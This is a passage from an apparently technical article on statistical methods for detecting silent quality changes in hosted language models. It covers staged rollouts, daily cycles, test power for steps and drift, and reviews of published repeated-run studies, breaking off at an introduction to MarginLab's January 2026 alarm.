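The best reason to expect gradual change is that providers often release new software in stages. Anthropic fixed its routing error on 4 September 2025 but did not finish rolling out the fix until 18 September. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), gives 4 September as the end of the problem, so an evaluator who relied on that date might have treated two weeks of mixed results as normal. After the Claude Code problems in 2026, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make its models less capable,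 which could make gradual change more common.

If a change lowers the score by 4 points and is extended to an equal additional share of requests each day for 14 days, the expected score falls by 0.29 points a day, about a quarter of the noise in one run. The scores would then look much like readings from an ageing column, but each individual answer would still come from either the old version or the new one.

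The pattern an evaluator sees also depends on how the provider divides the traffic. If the provider moves whole accounts to the new version, each evaluator sees a single step, on a date that varies by account, and the slope appears only in an average over many accounts. If it instead sends 1%, 10%, 50% and then 100% of requests to the new version, an evaluator sees four steps, with most of the change in the last two.

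### Daily cycles

Server load varies smoothly over the day, so any effect of load on quality should vary smoothly too. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or load. That rules out a deliberate policy but not accidental effects. The compiler fault of 2025 produced wrong results only for certain batch sizes, which depend on traffic, so a fault like this could come and go with the time of day, although Anthropic doesn't say that this one did. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some providers might switch to lighter models at peak times but give no example.

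A daily cycle can look like slow drift if the evaluator's schedule slips. Suppose each run takes half an hour and the harness waits 24 hours after it ends before starting the next, so that each run starts half an hour later in the day. If the first run starts at the busiest time, the 25th starts twelve hours away from it, perhaps at the quietest. The scores would rise slowly for 24 days and then fall again, even though the model followed the same cycle every day.

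### Gains on some items and losses on others

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, but it improved on questions that require several pieces of knowledge. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction on both tasks. These results show that one update can bring both gains and losses, which may cancel out in a benchmark's average. They aren't evidence of silent drift under a fixed model name, because the paper compared different dated versions.

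Anthropic's instruction to keep replies short had uneven effects of this kind. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss in the evaluations Anthropic ran. When the company later used a broader set, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that had been one of ten equally weighted evaluations and the other nine had stayed the same, the average would have fallen by only 0.3%.

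### Which shapes resemble instrument drift?

Every shape has some counterpart in the laboratory, but only some of them resemble the slow, continuous drift that makes chemists randomise.

| Shape | Effect on daily scores | Laboratory counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting step | One move to a new level | Sudden loss of sensitivity |
| Temporary step | A move and a return | Air bubble passing through the pump |
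| Staged rollout | A slope or staircase, then a new level | Ageing column, for as long as the rollout lasts |
| Some requests only | A small shift, or wide scatter if routing is sticky | One faulty needle in an injector with several |
| Daily cycle | None if runs start at a fixed hour, otherwise scatter or a slow wave | Laboratory warming up during the day |
| Mixed effects on items | Little or no movement | Compounds whose signals drift in opposite directions |

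A staged rollout most closely resembles gradual drift when the provider randomly assigns each request to the old or new version. The next closest is a daily cycle in scores, when the evaluation runs at a slowly shifting time of day. Both make scores from neighbouring runs similar and move them gradually in one direction for weeks.

Most of the documented changes were steps, or faults that affected part of the traffic. Slow change is probably underreported, because users notice abrupt faults and the largest monitoring study used a rule that would have missed gradual ones. A loss of 0.05 points a day would be unlikely to cause complaints, yet would add up to 4.5 points in three months. Still, none of these sources documents a model that declined steadily for months under an unchanged name, and no known process in a hosted model accumulates with use as residue does on an ion source. Even the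 gradual part of a rollout ends when the new version reaches all requests, so a straight line fitted to those two weeks would wrongly predict further losses.

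## How large a change would these tests catch?

Most documented changes to hosted models were steps. A white-noise test can detect a step only because the step makes neighbouring scores similar, and that similarity is weak unless the step is larger than the noise in a single run.

### The autocorrelation that a step creates

Suppose independent noise gives each daily score a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the expected score falls by $d$ standard deviations after a fraction $f$ of the runs. The average of the whole series then lies between the two levels. Before the step, the expected score is $(1-f)d\sigma$ above this average, and afterwards it is $fd\sigma$ below. The step therefore adds a variance of

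$$f(1-f)^2d^2\sigma^2 + (1-f)f^2d^2\sigma^2 = f(1-f)d^2\sigma^2.$$

Almost every pair of neighbouring runs falls on the same side of the step, so neighbours share this part of the variance. They don't share the noise. Dividing the shared variance by the total gives the autocorrelation,

$$\rho \approx \frac{f(1-f)d^2}{1+f(1-f)d^2},$$

at any lag that is short compared with the series. Climatologists have an equivalent formula for rainfall records, in which moving a rain gauge can cause a step. Leander and Buishand, in *Rainfall Generator for the Meuse Basin*, give the expected von Neumann ratio after a step as about $2/(1+f(1-f)d^2)$.

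If the running example has a step of 1.1 points halfway through the month, $d$ is 1 and $f$ is 0.5, so the autocorrelation is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The ratio would be about 1.6, which is within the 1.5 to 2.5 that Stat-Ease's manual gives as a rough guide to acceptable values.

### What 30 runs can detect

In 30 runs of pure noise, the lag-1 autocorrelation has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18. A one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for positive correlation, therefore needs a value of at least 0.30. With a true autocorrelation of 0.2, its power (the chance of detecting the change) is about

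$$\Phi(\rho\sqrt{n}-1.645) = \Phi(0.2\sqrt{30}-1.645) \approx 0.29,$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal value falls below the number in brackets.

An evaluator who knew the date of the change in advance could compare the 15 runs before it with the 15 after. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the power is $\Phi(d\sqrt{n}/2-1.645)$, or about 86%.

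A CUSUM test doesn't need the date. It adds up the deviations from the average and looks for the largest total:

$$S_k = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}\sum_{t=1}^{k}(y_t-\bar{y}).$$

If the score drops halfway through, the early deviations are mostly positive, so $S_k$ climbs until the step and then falls back to zero. Its expected peak is $f(1-f)d\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.37 here, compared with a one-sided 5% threshold of about 1.22. *Power of Change-Point Tests for Long-Range Dependent Data* (2013) gives the formula for the power in long series of independent values, and the power here is about 79%.

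| Test | Power with 30 runs, step of 1.1 points | Runs for 80% power, step of 1.1 points | Runs for 80% power, step of 0.55 points | Step detected with 80% power in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before against after, known date | 86% | 25 | 100 | 1.0 points |
| CUSUM, unknown date | 79% | 31 | 120 | 1.1 points |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 29% | 155 | 1,800 | 2.0 points |

These approximate figures assume one lasting step in the middle of the series, independent noise of constant size and a one-sided test at the 5% level. The figures for the first two tests also assume that the evaluator already knows the noise floor.

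With one run a day, 155 runs take five months and 1,800 take almost five years. Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, the endpoint would change about four times over the longer period, so the calculation for a single step would no longer apply.

### Why small steps are so expensive

Halving the step quadruples the number of runs that the known-date comparison needs, but multiplies the number for the lag-1 test by almost 12. For still smaller steps, each halving multiplies it by nearly 16. The required numbers for 80% power are

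$$n_{\text{known date}} = \frac{2.49^2}{f(1-f)d^2}, \qquad n_{\text{lag 1}} = \left(\frac{2.49}{\rho}\right)^2 \approx \frac{2.49^2}{f^2(1-f)^2d^4} \text{ for small } d.$$

The known-date comparison averages the scores, and each score contains a shift proportional to $d$. The lag-1 test averages products of neighbouring residuals, and the step contributes only $f(1-f)d^2$ to each product, which is very small when $d$ is well below 1.

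Using more lags recovers some of the lost power. Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, prove that in a long series, a break in the mean adds the same constant to the autocovariance (the autocorrelation before division by the variance) at every lag. For a single step, the constant is $f(1-f)$ times the squared size of the step. Adding up several autocorrelations therefore accumulates the effect of the step, while the random errors partly cancel. With 30 runs and a step of 1.1 points, adding up the first five autocorrelations raises the power from 29% to roughly 60%. If the number of lags grows in proportion to the series, the required number of runs depends on $d^2$ again instead of $d^4$.

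Extra lags help less in a short series because the autocorrelation produced by a step weakens as the lag increases. For a step in the middle, it disappears at a third of the series length, which is ten lags for 30 runs. The Ljung-Box test also gains less from extra lags because it squares each autocorrelation, which discards the information that a step makes them all positive.

Larger runs help more than additional runs. If the evaluator sends every item $R$ times a day, the variance of the daily score falls by a factor of $R$, as Zhou and colleagues show. Sending the 500 items four times a day would halve the noise and raise $d$ for a 0.55-point step from 0.5 to 1. The lag-1 test would then need 155 days and 310,000 answers, instead of about 1,800 days and 900,000 answers with one pass a day. The known-date comparison would need about 50,000 answers either way.

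### Early steps, slow drift and very short series

The factor $f(1-f)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the step comes in the middle of a series. If the step of 1.1 points comes after the third of 30 runs instead, the factor falls to 0.09. The power of the lag-1 test then falls to about 12%, and the power of the known-date comparison falls to about 50%.

Gradual drift is harder to detect than a step of the same total size, because most scores stay closer to the average under gradual drift. A steady decline of 1.1 points over the month adds about a third as much variance as a mid-month step of the same size. The lag-1 test again has about 12% power, compared with about 50% for a test of the slope.

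Some standard tests have no chance at all with very few runs. *Bootstrap Pettitt test for detecting change point in hydroclimatological data* (2024) examined the Pettitt test, which uses the ranks of the values to look for a step at an unknown date. In 10,000 simulated series of ten values each, the test detected no changes. The usual formula for its p-value probably explains this. With ten values, the smallest possible result is

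$$2\exp\left(\frac{-6\times 25^2}{10^3+10^2}\right) \approx 0.066,$$

which is above 0.05. The ten scores analysed earlier reach this minimum, because each of the first five is higher than all of the last five, and they would still pass.

Noisy series often pass these tests because the noise hides changes. Wijngaard, Klein Tank and Können (2003), in *Homogeneity of 20th Century European Daily Temperature and Precipitation Series*, applied four tests to European weather records from 1946 to 1999. They classed 61% of the temperature series as doubtful or suspect, but only 13% of the rainfall series. They attribute the better result for rainfall to its high variability. If a small benchmark passes more often than a large one, noise may be the reason there too.

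### Changes that no number of runs reveals

More runs don't help if the change leaves no pattern in the scores. There are at least three ways this can happen.

The provider may have changed the model before the first run, and these tests would miss that change. Suppose a new version went live on 20 February and the evaluator began on 1 March. Every score comes from the new version, so $f$ is 0, the autocorrelation is 0, and the variance is normal for that version. The evaluator would need results from before 20 February to detect the change.

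These tests can miss a change when gains and losses cancel. Suppose an update makes the model fail ten items that it always passed, and pass ten others that it always failed. The expected score stays the same, and so does the noise, since all 20 items still give the same result every day. The scores therefore behave as if nothing had changed, although the model now gives different results on 4% of the benchmark. Comparing individual items before and after the update would show the change immediately.

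Weather records contain a real case of this kind. Between 1948 and 1959, the Dutch station at Eelde got a ventilated instrument hut, moved from the city to the airport and had its sensor lowered. Wijngaard and colleagues found hardly any trace of these changes in the annual mean temperature. But the average difference between the daily maximum and minimum rose by about 1 °C, and its von Neumann ratio was 0.55. An evaluator can similarly test scores for separate groups of items as well as the total, but needs to choose the groups in advance.

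The third case is a daily cycle that the evaluator always samples at the same point. Suppose the expected score at hour $h$ is

$$50 + 2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(h-21)}{24}\right),$$

so the model scores 52% at 21:00 and 48% at 09:00. An evaluator who runs the benchmark at 09:00 every day gets an average of 48% with ordinary noise around it, however long the series. Alternating between 09:00 and 21:00 would give a lag-1 autocorrelation of about −0.77 and a lag-2 autocorrelation of about +0.77. A one-sided test for positive lag-1 correlation would still miss the cycle, but Ljung-Box would find it.

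### Changes that affect only some requests

If a fault lowers scores by 30 points on the requests it reaches, the overall score falls by 30 points multiplied by the share of requests affected. In Anthropic's routing error of August 2025, that share ranged from under 1% to 16%, so a 30-point fault would have lowered the overall score by anywhere from under 0.3 points to 4.8 points.

A fault that affects 1% of requests reaches about five of the 500 in a run and reduces the number of correct answers by 1.5 on average. The score falls by 0.3 points, or 0.27 standard deviations. If the fault begins halfway through the series and persists, the known-date comparison needs about 330 runs for 80% power. The lag-1 test needs about 18,600, or 51 years of daily runs.

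When the same fault affects 16% of requests, the model gets 24 fewer answers right and the score falls by 4.8 points, or 4.4 standard deviations. Comparing a single run before the fault with a single run during it would detect that fall more than 90% of the time. If the fault begins halfway through a 30-run series, the known-date comparison has 80% power when about 3% of requests are affected, and the lag-1 test needs about 7% to reach the same power.

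If the same fault affects only one of the 30 runs, the autocorrelation is about −0.01, so a white-noise test does not detect it. But anyone who plotted the series would notice that one score was more than four standard deviations below the rest.

### Correlated noise and revised graders

So far the noise has been independent from day to day. Suppose instead that server load or something else outside the model gives neighbouring scores a correlation of 0.2, which fades to 0.04 after two days and 0.008 after three. This produces the same lag-1 correlation as a mid-series step of 1.1 points. Even though the model never changed, the lag-1 test would raise an alarm in about 29% of 30-run series and in almost all series that are long enough.

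This kind of noise also raises the false-alarm rates of the other tests, because it multiplies the variance of a long-run average by (1 + 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 1.5. The rate rises from 5% to about 9% for the known-date comparison and to about 14% for the CUSUM test.

In principle, autocorrelations at higher lags can distinguish correlated noise from a step, because correlated noise fades within a few days and the effect of a step doesn't. With 155 runs, each autocorrelation has a standard deviation of 0.08, so the lag-2 values of 0.04 for correlated noise and 0.2 for a step are two standard deviations apart. With 30 runs, they are less than one standard deviation apart.

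*Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies how to test whether noise is correlated when the mean also shifts. In one simulation, each series had 10,000 values with independent noise and 100 mean shifts. The Box-Pierce test, an older relative of Ljung-Box, found significant autocorrelation in every series. This was a false alarm for the paper's purpose, but an evaluator looking for drift would count it as a success. The drift was easy to detect because the shifts were so large that the expected lag-1 autocorrelation was almost 0.9.

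Liu and colleagues then subtracted each segment's own average, using the true dates of the shifts. The test still found autocorrelation in 17% of series with normally distributed noise when it used one lag, and in 41% when it used eight, instead of the intended 5%. This happened because subtracting an average introduces a slight negative correlation. An evaluator who corrects for every change in a provider's changelog and then tests what remains could have the same problem if the changes are frequent.

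Their own test combines differences at several lags so that shifts in the mean cancel out. It kept close to the 5% rate in most settings, but it needs long series. The 95% limits on its autocorrelation plot are at least $\pm 1.96\sqrt{6/n}$. For 30 runs that is ±0.88, so only an extreme correlation would exceed them.

Another response is to estimate the correlation from the scores and widen the limits of the CUSUM test accordingly. Casini and colleagues show that this can fail because a real break inflates the estimated correlation, which makes the test less likely to detect the break. In the running example, a simple correction based on the first five autocorrelations would put the variance at about 2.7 times its true value, reducing the power of the CUSUM test from 79% to roughly 20%. Including more lags, which helps a white-noise test detect a step, tends to make this correction worse.

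The conflict is sharpest for noise with long memory, in which even values far apart in the series are correlated. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) proves that if a common method for counting breaks treats such noise as white, the probability that it finds at least one false break approaches 1 as the series grows. Tests that allow for long memory can instead miss real shifts. In simulations for *From nonstationarity to stationarity via $1/f$ noise* (2026), neither of two tests reliably detected a mid-series shift of slightly less than one standard deviation, even with 2,000 values. To find out whether benchmark scores have long-memory noise, an evaluator would need a long series from a hosted model known not to have changed.

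A revised grader creates a step in the scores, just as a revised model does. If a stricter version replaces the original on day 16 and marks 1.1% of answers differently, the calculations above apply unchanged. Regrading the stored answers with one version of the grader removes this step.

Where that isn't possible, a group of models can serve as the reference. Leander and Buishand subtract the average of neighbouring rainfall stations from each record, so that changes in the climate cancel out and changes at one station remain. Evaluators can do the same with several hosted models that share a harness and grader. For rainfall, the subtraction can also greatly reduce the noise, because neighbouring stations get much the same weather. For hosted models it adds noise, but averaging several reference models adds less than using one. With four reference models, the standard deviation of the difference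 is 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 for one. If one of the four changes, a quarter of its change appears in the difference with the opposite sign.

### Testing every day

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. Suppose an evaluator knows the model's normal score and raises an alarm whenever a daily score falls below the 5% limit, which is 1.8 points under normal. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is $1-0.95^{30}$, or 79%, and the evaluator can expect about 18 false alarms in a year.

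Retesting the whole series each time a new score arrives causes fewer false alarms than running independent tests, because successive tests use mostly the same data, but the risk still accumulates. If an evaluator runs a two-sided 5% test at ten equally spaced points in a growing series, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. If testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is eventually certain.

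Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends treating such monitoring as one continuing procedure. It calculates a detection statistic $W_t$ after each observation and raises an alarm at the first time

$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t > b\}.$$

The evaluator chooses the threshold $b$ to limit false alarms while the model behaves normally, then tries to detect a real change with little delay. Xie also suggests methods that remain valid no matter when the evaluator looks at the data or stops.

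Reducing false alarms makes the test less sensitive. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% over a year of daily scores, the evaluator in the example would have to allow a risk of about 0.014% per day. The limit would then be 4.0 points below normal instead of 1.8. A lasting fall of two points would usually go unnoticed on any one day, which is why monitoring procedures generally combine several days.

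The number of false alarms tends to grow with the number of models tested. Chauvin and colleagues tracked endpoints for about 375,000 endpoint-hours. Testing each one every hour at the 5% level would have raised about 19,000 false alarms, so they chose a much stricter rule.

### When is a general test worth the extra runs?

Every comparison above assumed a step, so the results may understate the usefulness of white-noise tests. A known-date comparison requires a date, and a CUSUM test works best when the mean shifts once, but a white-noise test requires no guess about the shape of the drift. Wijngaard and colleagues included the von Neumann ratio alongside three step tests because it can respond to departures from a stable series that aren't strict steps.

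The lag-1 test does have an advantage when a model changes back and forth. Suppose a provider alternates between two versions every five days, and their scores differ by 2.2 points. Comparing the first half of a long series with the second half would show almost no difference. The CUSUM total would rise for five days and fall for the next five, so it would never grow large. The lag-1 autocorrelation would be about 0.3, and the lag-1 test would have 80% power after about 70 runs.

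Even here, comparing the observed variance with the noise floor would work better than the lag-1 autocorrelation test. It would need only about 20 runs, because the alternation doubles the variance, but it depends on an accurate noise floor, which the autocorrelation test doesn't need. For a single step of 1.1 points, the autocorrelation test works better, needing 155 runs while the variance check needs around 240.

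Rainfall records show that irregular changes occur in practice. Leander and Buishand tested 18 Belgian and French records from 1928 to 1998, each relative to the average of other stations. At the 1% level, the von Neumann ratio indicated a problem in 11 records, and the CUSUM statistic for a single shift in only five. At Thimister in Belgium, their analyses suggested two breaks, around 1948 and 1967. The von Neumann ratio detected a problem there (0.71, where values below 1.45 are significant), but the single-shift statistic did not (1.39, where values above 1.53 are significant). Some of the extra detections may be false, because a faulty station also distorts the average used as the reference for its neighbours.

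A related CUSUM statistic, the difference between the highest and lowest totals, is more sensitive to two opposite shifts. It indicated a problem in nine of the 18 records. An evaluator who expects temporary faults can therefore choose a test suited to them and lose less power than with a white-noise test.

A white-noise test's generality is worth the loss of power when runs are cheap, the series has hundreds of them, and the evaluator has no idea what kind of change to expect. With 30 daily runs, the evaluator should use a white-noise test only in addition to a test for a step. If a changelog or a burst of user complaints gives a date before the evaluator looks at the scores, the most powerful of these options is to compare the runs before and after that date.

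A significant von Neumann ratio also doesn't show when the change happened, so the evaluator has to search the whole period for a cause. Wijngaard and colleagues used station histories to look for the causes of breaks they detected in doubtful or suspect series from 1946 to 1999. They could trace about 65% of the breaks in temperature series and 90% of those in rainfall series to documented changes at the stations. Evaluators can keep equivalent records for their own harness and grader, but for the hosted model they depend on what the provider publishes.

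## What have long series of repeated runs shown?

Few people have published long series of repeated runs on a hosted model. The most detailed one covers three months and shows no drift, but its figures only weakly support its claim about daily and weekly cycles.

### One physics task, 6,930 answers

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one OpenAI snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the same physics task ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They kept the prompt the same and the temperature at 1. They marked each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The average mark was 0.632, and the standard deviation of single answers was 0.260.

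They suspected that quality varies with server load. People use chatbots more in working hours, and a provider might handle the demand by shortening prompts or sending requests to compressed models. To test this, they averaged the ten answers from each time point and filled in a few missing values, which gave a series of 702 values.

A straight line fitted to the series had no significant slope (p = 0.303). The estimated change over the period was 1.4 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of about the same size. A steady drift therefore had to total about 4 points to have an 80% chance of detection. The test could have missed a smaller drift or any change that affected only other tasks.

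Tschisgale and Wulff then looked for cycles with Fourier analysis, which describes a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies and calculates each wave's power, or share of the variance. White noise has the same expected power at every frequency, so a tall peak suggests a cycle. They shuffled the series 1,000 times and counted a peak as significant if its power was higher than in 95% of the shuffled series at that frequency. This is a permutation test for white noise that checks for cycles instead of similarity between neighbouring values.

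Six frequencies passed, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff attributed 20.3% of the variance to these cycles and calculated that the cycles combined could move the score by 14 points from peak to trough.

There was no peak at 24 hours, where one would expect a daily cycle. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by a daily rhythm that changes over the week, which produces waves at 1 + 1/7 and 1 − 1/7 cycles per day, with periods of 21 and 28 hours. The 21.0-hour peak fits exactly and the 30.9-hour peak roughly. They attribute the 9.6-hour peak to a similar pair around 2 cycles per day, whose periods they give as 10.6 and 9.2 hours. But 2 − 1/7 and 2 + 1/7 cycles per day correspond to 12.9 and 11.2 hours, so the explanation doesn't fit this peak.

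The averages by weekday and hour are also weak evidence. Scores were generally lower between 21:00 and 03:00 in Germany, which is afternoon and evening in New York, so American demand could explain the pattern. The best time was Wednesday at 09:00 and the worst was Tuesday at 03:00. But with 56 combinations of weekday and hour, and about 125 answers for each, the best and worst should differ by about 11 points even if quality never changed. Tschisgale and Wulff urge caution about server load as an explanation, because an old snapshot may run on dedicated machines.

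### Does the noise leave room for the cycles?

The following check uses only the paper's figures but is not from the paper. It works like the excess-variance check described earlier and takes the noise floor from the scatter of single answers.

A single answer has a variance of 0.260², or 0.0676. If answers vary only by chance, the average of ten has a variance of 0.00676. The observed variance of the averages was 0.0829², or 0.00687, so chance alone explains almost all of it.

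Real cycles would have made the averages vary more. Suppose cycles account for a share $c$ of the variance $V$ of the averages. Averaging ten answers reduces the random part tenfold but leaves the cycle intact, because all ten answers come from the same moment. So

$$V = \frac{0.0676 - cV}{10} + cV, \qquad V = \frac{0.00676}{1-0.9c}.$$

For $c$ = 0.203, $V$ is 0.0083. A variance estimated from 702 values has a standard error of about 5% of its value, so the observed variance is about three standard errors too low for cycles as large as the paper reports.

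| | Variance of ten-answer averages | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from chance alone | 0.0068 | 0.082 |
| Expected if cycles make up 10% | 0.0074 | 0.086 |
| Expected if cycles make up 20.3% | 0.0083 | 0.091 |
| Observed | 0.0069 | 0.083 |

The number of peaks is unremarkable too. The analysis tested about 88 frequencies, each against its own 5% threshold, so about four should pass by chance. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass about 28% of the time. But neighbouring frequencies share some power, which makes clusters of peaks more common, and the 7.3-day and 5.5-day peaks are neighbours.

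The 20.3% figure is too high even if the cycles are real, because it counts all the power at the six frequencies as cyclical. Noise has power at those frequencies as well. With the paper's settings (segments of 175 values and a window that widens each peak by a factor of 1.5), white noise with the observed variance would have an average power of

$$\frac{2\times1.5\times0.00687}{175} \approx 0.00012$$

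at each frequency, and the 5% threshold would be about 0.00021. The six peaks have powers from 0.000207 to 0.000271, so they range from just at that threshold to about 30% above it. Their sum is 0.00139. Subtracting the noise leaves about 0.0007, or 10% of the variance.

Cycles of that size are possible, since they would put the expected variance at 0.0074, only 1.4 standard errors above the observed value. The figures are compatible with real variation of up to about 13%. The test for a trend also gives a small hint of slow variation, because its standard error, which allows for autocorrelation, is about a third larger than white noise would give. That may reflect weak correlation between neighbouring times, or only the imprecision of such estimates.

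A reanalysis of the public data would settle the question. The simplest step is to test whether ten answers from the same time resemble one another more than answers from different times. A second is to record the highest peak at any frequency in each shuffled series and set a single threshold from these values, which limits the risk of even one false peak to 5%. A third is to estimate the weekly pattern from the first half of the series and test whether it predicts the second half. An ordinary lag-1 test would also help, because cycles of the reported size would produce an autocorrelation of about 0.09, which the test would have about a 75% chance of detecting with 702 values.

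The study also circulated under the title *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*. In April 2026, its page on Sciety, a site that gathers public reviews of preprints, had no discussion.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored the same snapshot through OpenAI's API from June to December 2025, which includes all three months of the physics study, and flagged no change. This is evidence against a large, lasting step, but not against a daily cycle, which cancels out because their method compares one day's average with the next.

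### The same request within a day and across days

Tschisgale and Wulff could estimate the noise because they sent ten requests at each time. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, show what can go wrong without such repeats. They used a hosted model as a judge to rank ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem. Before relying on it, they sent 100 requests, then sent byte-identical copies at least 24 hours later. They had decided in advance that at least 99 of the 100 rankings should match. Only 78 did, although the model name and all other recorded details in the responses stayed the same.

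Zhu and Zhang first called this "overnight drift". To test that interpretation, they sent the same 100 requests ten more times, five times a day on two days, with at least two hours between rounds. If the model had changed overnight, rounds from different days would agree less often than rounds from the same day. The median agreement was 0.805 within a day and 0.800 across days. The original 0.78 was therefore ordinary noise, and repeating the requests within one afternoon would have revealed it. The 1,000 requests cost about three yuan.

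The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.03 to 0.04, so a small overnight change could have gone undetected. A second experiment in August 2026 covered five days and gave almost the same result, with agreement of 0.815 within a day and 0.810 across days, and a narrower interval of −0.01 to 0.03. On one of the five days, agreement within the day was only 0.78, compared with 0.825 on the best days. That spread exceeded the limit of 0.03 that Zhu and Zhang had set beforehand. The limit was not a significance threshold, so the unusual day may be due to chance. Zhu and Zhang recorded nothing before that day's measurements that distinguished it from the other days.

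An agreement of 80% understates how similar the rankings were, because swapping any two of the ten candidates counts as a failure. In the original 100 repeats, the judge chose the same winner 95 times and put 98.6% of pairs of candidates in the same order. Of the 22 rankings that changed, 11 differed only by one swap of neighbouring candidates. Many of the candidates were about equally good, so tiny numerical differences could reverse their order.

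Zhu and Zhang then compared four providers' models, with five rounds a day on two days for each.

| Provider | Median agreement within a day | Within a day minus across days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.879 | 0.000 |
| OpenAI | 0.850 | 0.000 |
| Qwen | 0.775 | −0.005 |
| Mistral | 0.740 | 0.000 |

None of the four showed an overnight change, and all had a substantial noise floor. The table isn't a ranking of the providers' services, because the models differ in ability and the results come from one type of task.

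Some providers attach a "system fingerprint" to each response, a code meant to identify the configuration that produced it. These fingerprints didn't predict whether answers agreed. OpenAI returned 19 different fingerprints in one day's rounds, and pairs of answers with the same fingerprint agreed slightly less often (0.854) than pairs with different ones (0.884). DeepSeek returned the same fingerprint throughout, but its rankings still changed 12% of the time. Mistral and Qwen returned no fingerprints.

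Because the noise arises in each request, averaging over several requests reduces it, but waiting for another day does not. In a simulation based on the measured noise, Zhu and Zhang combined several rankings into one by adding up each candidate's positions. Two combined rankings were identical 94% of the time when each used three requests, and 99.9% when each used nine.

### Noise that grows with server load

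Zhu and Zhang tested whether load affects the noise by running an open-weight judge on their own server, with batch-independent arithmetic routines like Thinking Machines Lab's. Repeated rankings disagreed 1.28% of the time when the server was otherwise idle and 10.75% of the time when eight other streams of requests ran alongside.

These figures leave out malformed rankings. If each of those counts as a disagreement, the rates are 7.2% and 17.0%, and the increase is only 2.4-fold. Either way, load increased the noise while the weights and software stayed the same. Unlike in Thinking Machines Lab's test, the routines did not remove all the variation. Zhu and Zhang tested one model on one type of graphics processor and don't claim that load causes the noise at commercial providers.

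The result matters for drift tests because white noise has a constant variance. If an item has a pass probability $p$, two independent runs give different results for it with probability $2p(1-p)$. The within-item variance is therefore half the rate of disagreement. Suppose that the pass or fail marks on a 500-item benchmark disagreed at the same rates as these rankings. The standard deviation of a run score would then be

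$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0128/2}{500}} \approx 0.4 \text{ points when idle}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.1075/2}{500}} \approx 1.0 \text{ point under load}.$$

If an evaluator measured the noise floor in a quiet week and then ran the benchmark for 30 busy days, the excess-variance check would almost certainly give a false alarm, because its statistic would average about 240 and the 5% threshold is 43. A noise floor measured in a busy week could make the check miss a real change in a quiet month. A lag-1 test is less vulnerable because it barely responds to a change in scatter alone.

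The remedy is to measure the noise throughout the series. An evaluator can run the benchmark twice in quick succession each day, estimate the noise from the items on which the two runs disagree, and compare it with the variation between days.

### Daily scores without a noise floor

Most published series have one run per date, so they contain no direct estimate of the noise. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on a benchmark of about 100 everyday tasks, such as identifying birds, reading a transit map and decoding a cipher. The tests ran at 2 a.m. each day from 17 to 31 August 2026, but less often for the more expensive models. The full set costs about $50 a day.

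No model's scores rose or fell consistently, but they fluctuated enough to change the ranking. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues take this as a sign that models may both improve and get worse after release. Ordinary noise is enough to explain these changes. The two best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, averaged 73% and 72%. If their answers were as consistent as those in Zhou and colleagues' coding study, each daily score would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and the weaker model would score higher on more than a third of days.

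DeepSeek's two models fluctuated most, possibly because of the benchmark's design. They can't process images, so they were tested on only the 35 text tasks. A model's score is the average of its scores on each group of tasks, and one of the four text groups has only five tasks. One changed answer in that group moves a text-only model's score by 5 points, compared with 1.8 points for a model tested on all eleven groups.

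The scores also depend on speed. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it takes more than five minutes, and Kimi K2.6 exceeded that limit on 8% of its tasks. A busier server could lower the model's score even if its answers stayed the same.

In an earlier trial, from 20 to 28 July, GPT-5.6 Sol's performance seemed to get worse within days. This is the benchmark's best candidate for a real change, and on 29 July OpenAI said in a post on X that it had changed the model after release. The timing supports a connection, but a nine-day series with one run at a time gives little basis for judging whether the dip was larger than the noise.

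A longer series also leaves the cause of variation unclear. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked several GPT models for 18 months on a fixed set of problems about bandgaps, which largely determine whether a material conducts electricity. Results varied by 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned GPT model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and up to 43% for GPT-4o. The paper says that either changes at the provider or randomness in the model could be responsible.

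A maximum variation is hard to interpret without knowing the noise floor and the number of measurements. In pure noise, the gap between the highest and lowest of three values averages 1.7 standard deviations, and for 18 values it averages 3.6. A series can therefore appear less stable just because someone measured it more often. Still, the 43% for GPT-4o is large enough to need an explanation.

### MarginLab's alarm in January 2026

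Public trackers go further and raise alarms. Every day, MarginLab runs 50 software problems from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It uses Claude Code as customers do, without a custom harness, so it measures the model and the agent together.

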